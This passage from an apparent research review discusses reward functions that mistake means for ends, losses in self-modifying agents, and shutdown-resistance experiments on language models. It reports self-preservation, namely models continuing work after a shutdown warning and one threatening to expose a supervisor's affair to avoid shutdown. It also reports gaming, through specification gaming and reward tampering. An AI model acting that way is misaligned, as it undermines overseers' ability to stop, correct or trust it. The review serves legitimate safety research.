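Training also does not always determine how far ahead an agent seeks reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares agents that seek reward over a whole episode with agents that care only about the return on a single action. The two kinds typically behave alike, so they are equally useful, but the second may be less likely to try to take over.

### When a means becomes an end

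Sometimes the designers' reward function already contains the mistake. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study reward functions that reward things useful only as steps towards something else. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she does so for her health, an assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables has mistaken a means for an end, and will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

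In the formal version, an agent moves through three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental state gives −1, and the terminal state gives a large reward M before returning the agent to the common state. An agent trying to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It can stay in the instrumental state for any number of steps.

Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and brings a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the instrumental state a reward of 1 because it leads to something good. Under this faulty reward, the full cycle earns about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The agent stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

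Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a reward function that gives weight 1−β to true reward and weight β to the long-run value of each state. In this example, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 6%. They prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the agent gets stuck when M is large enough and ε small enough.

A common method of learning rewards from people's choices assumes that people compare only the rewards in the short sequences they are shown, but people also consider where each sequence leads. If each choice is between two single steps from the same state, then with enough data the method learns the value of each state and wrongly treats it as the reward. With longer sequences, it learns a mixture of value and reward.

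Survival fits this pattern well, although the three-state example contains no off switch. Being switched on achieves nothing by itself, but it has a high value because the agent can then do useful work, and it can stay on until somebody stops it. People who prefer a working machine to a broken one could therefore teach it that running is good in itself. Such an agent would no longer preserve itself only for the sake of its task, so it might stay on even when shutting down would serve the task better, as in the case of the bodyguard robot that has to block a bullet.

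The result depends on the highly rewarding state being hard to revisit and the useful but unrewarding state being easy to revisit. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in more complex environments with these features, but have proved it only for this one.

### Imperfect agents that modify themselves

Even an agent with the right goal may pursue it badly. The theorem that a realistic agent preserves its goal assumes that the agent never chooses a worse action than the best one available. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine what happens without this assumption. They define four imperfections, with ε as the size of the error in the first three:

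- An ε-optimiser may choose an action whose value is up to ε below the best.
- An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function that can be wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An ε-ignorant agent assigns probabilities to its next percept that can be wrong by up to ε.
- An impatient agent uses a discount factor lower than the correct one.

The first agent optimises badly, and the other three optimise perfectly with faulty knowledge. Tětek and colleagues ask how much value an agent can lose from step t onwards, measured at that step, after it has had t steps in which to modify itself. For the ε-optimiser, the expected loss can be as large as

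min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

To see why, suppose the agent's later versions will lose an amount δ from step t onwards. Discounting reduces this loss to γ^(t−1)δ at the start. The agent may overlook a discounted loss of up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is the most that any agent can lose.

With γ = 0.9, the maximum value is 10. Let ε be 0.1, which is 1% of that. The worst-case loss grows as follows:

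| Step | Worst-case loss | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.74 | 7.4% |
| 30 | 2.1 | 21% |
| 45 | 10 | 100% |

The agent can lose everything by step 45 because the first 44 steps carry 99% of the total weight. It could install a series of successors that work perfectly for 44 steps and then do nothing useful. At the start, the agent would calculate that this plan is within 1% of the best. With γ = 0.99 and the same 1% tolerance, it could not lose everything before step 460.

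A perfect optimiser discounts the distant future just as heavily, but it accepts no avoidable loss, so if one successor would do slightly worse than another at step 45, it picks the better one. When its knowledge is faulty, it may misjudge which successor is better, but its later versions still choose the actions that are best according to the same nearly correct knowledge. Their loss doesn't grow with time and has the same bound as the loss of an agent that can't modify itself.

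This constant loss may still be large. At γ = 0.9, an agent whose utility function is wrong by 0.01 per step can lose up to 0.2, or 2% of the maximum value. If its probabilities are wrong by 0.01, the upper bound is about 1.65, or 16.5%, because small prediction errors accumulate over a long future.

Tětek and colleagues show that an imperfect agent can deteriorate exponentially in the worst case. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, and that nobody corrects it. The result matters less to someone who discounts the future exactly as the agent does, since that person would regard the later losses as negligible. It matters more if the designers care about the distant future and chose a low γ only to make planning easier. It remains an open question whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself, since its reasoning about the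 imperfection could contain the same errors.

### Experiments with language models

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models resist shutdown. Unlike the agents in the theory, these models first learn to predict human-written text, and training with rewards adjusts them only later. Byrnes argues that most of their behaviour comes from imitating people, so tests of them provide little evidence about the agents he has in mind. The tests can still show how some trained systems behave.

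Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad gives more attention to a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which he considers the most comprehensive so far. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they told the models that the next use of this command would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which Thorstad calls the most capable of the thirteen, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

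The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when they told it to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, but fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested clearer instructions on three leading models. The models stopped resisting shutdown when told that the way to shut down was to keep requesting problems. They also stopped resisting when told the reason for the shutdown, which was that a more capable system would replace them. A system that valued its own survival should have resisted more after hearing this. One that cared only about getting the work done might not object, because its replacement could do the work. Omohundro's argument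 for self-preservation doesn't cover that case, since it requires that no other system will do the work.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future models probably will too. He denies that this is good evidence that they would resist shutdown when they were about to cause an existential catastrophe. The maths task involved no serious harm, and it was only one task in one study. After the added instructions, most of the resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions removed it elsewhere.

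The lack of serious harm matters for Thorstad's question about catastrophes, but much less for whether trained systems ever avoid shutdown. Three models, not just one, resisted in most trials before the researchers added instructions. Thorstad's point about unclear instructions seems stronger. The models had orders to finish a task and no explanation of why they should stop, so they may have resisted because of the task they had been given.

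He also doubts that the theoretical argument fills the gap. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and survival can serve one while conflicting with another. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when he asks. An agent might likewise prefer running to being off, but prefer to shut down when asked. A model that assigns value only to the outcome, and not to whether the agent obeyed, can't represent this preference.

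### What a model's stated reasons can show

Researchers can't identify a model's motive from its behaviour alone. A model that continues after a shutdown warning may be following its first instruction, imitating stories about machines that want to live, or calculating that it can achieve more by staying on. Reading the reasoning that many models write before they act doesn't settle the question either.

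Turner discusses the same difficulty for reward in a follow-up essay on TurnTrout. He separates two kinds of behaviour that people often call reward hacking. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing down the answers a test expects instead of solving the problem. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Turner thinks almost all the reward hacking people had observed in language models was specification gaming.

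Turner lists four possible explanations for a model writing that it should do something to get a higher reward. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or it may be repeating a common idea about AI from its training text. It may want reward as a means to some other goal, or it may value reward for itself. Only the last would contradict his claim about what training produces.

Turner supports his claim with an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers gradually encouraged a model to alter its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. Tampering was therefore rare in that setting, but a low rate is no better evidence of motive than a high one. A model might leave its reward function alone because it isn't pursuing reward, or because it hasn't learned that tampering would increase its reward.

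Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. In 2022, he thought that reward-seeking was unlikely to take hold because a network early in training would have learned nothing about reward. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The models may also have learned a stereotype of clever AI systems that always pursue reward, and may come to act it out. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

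He has also said that he would be proved wrong if, after ordinary training, a system chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. To refute his second prediction, which concerns the cause of this behaviour, researchers would also need evidence that it came from reinforcement learning and not from the stereotype. They could, for instance, reproduce it in a model that had never been trained on text about AI.
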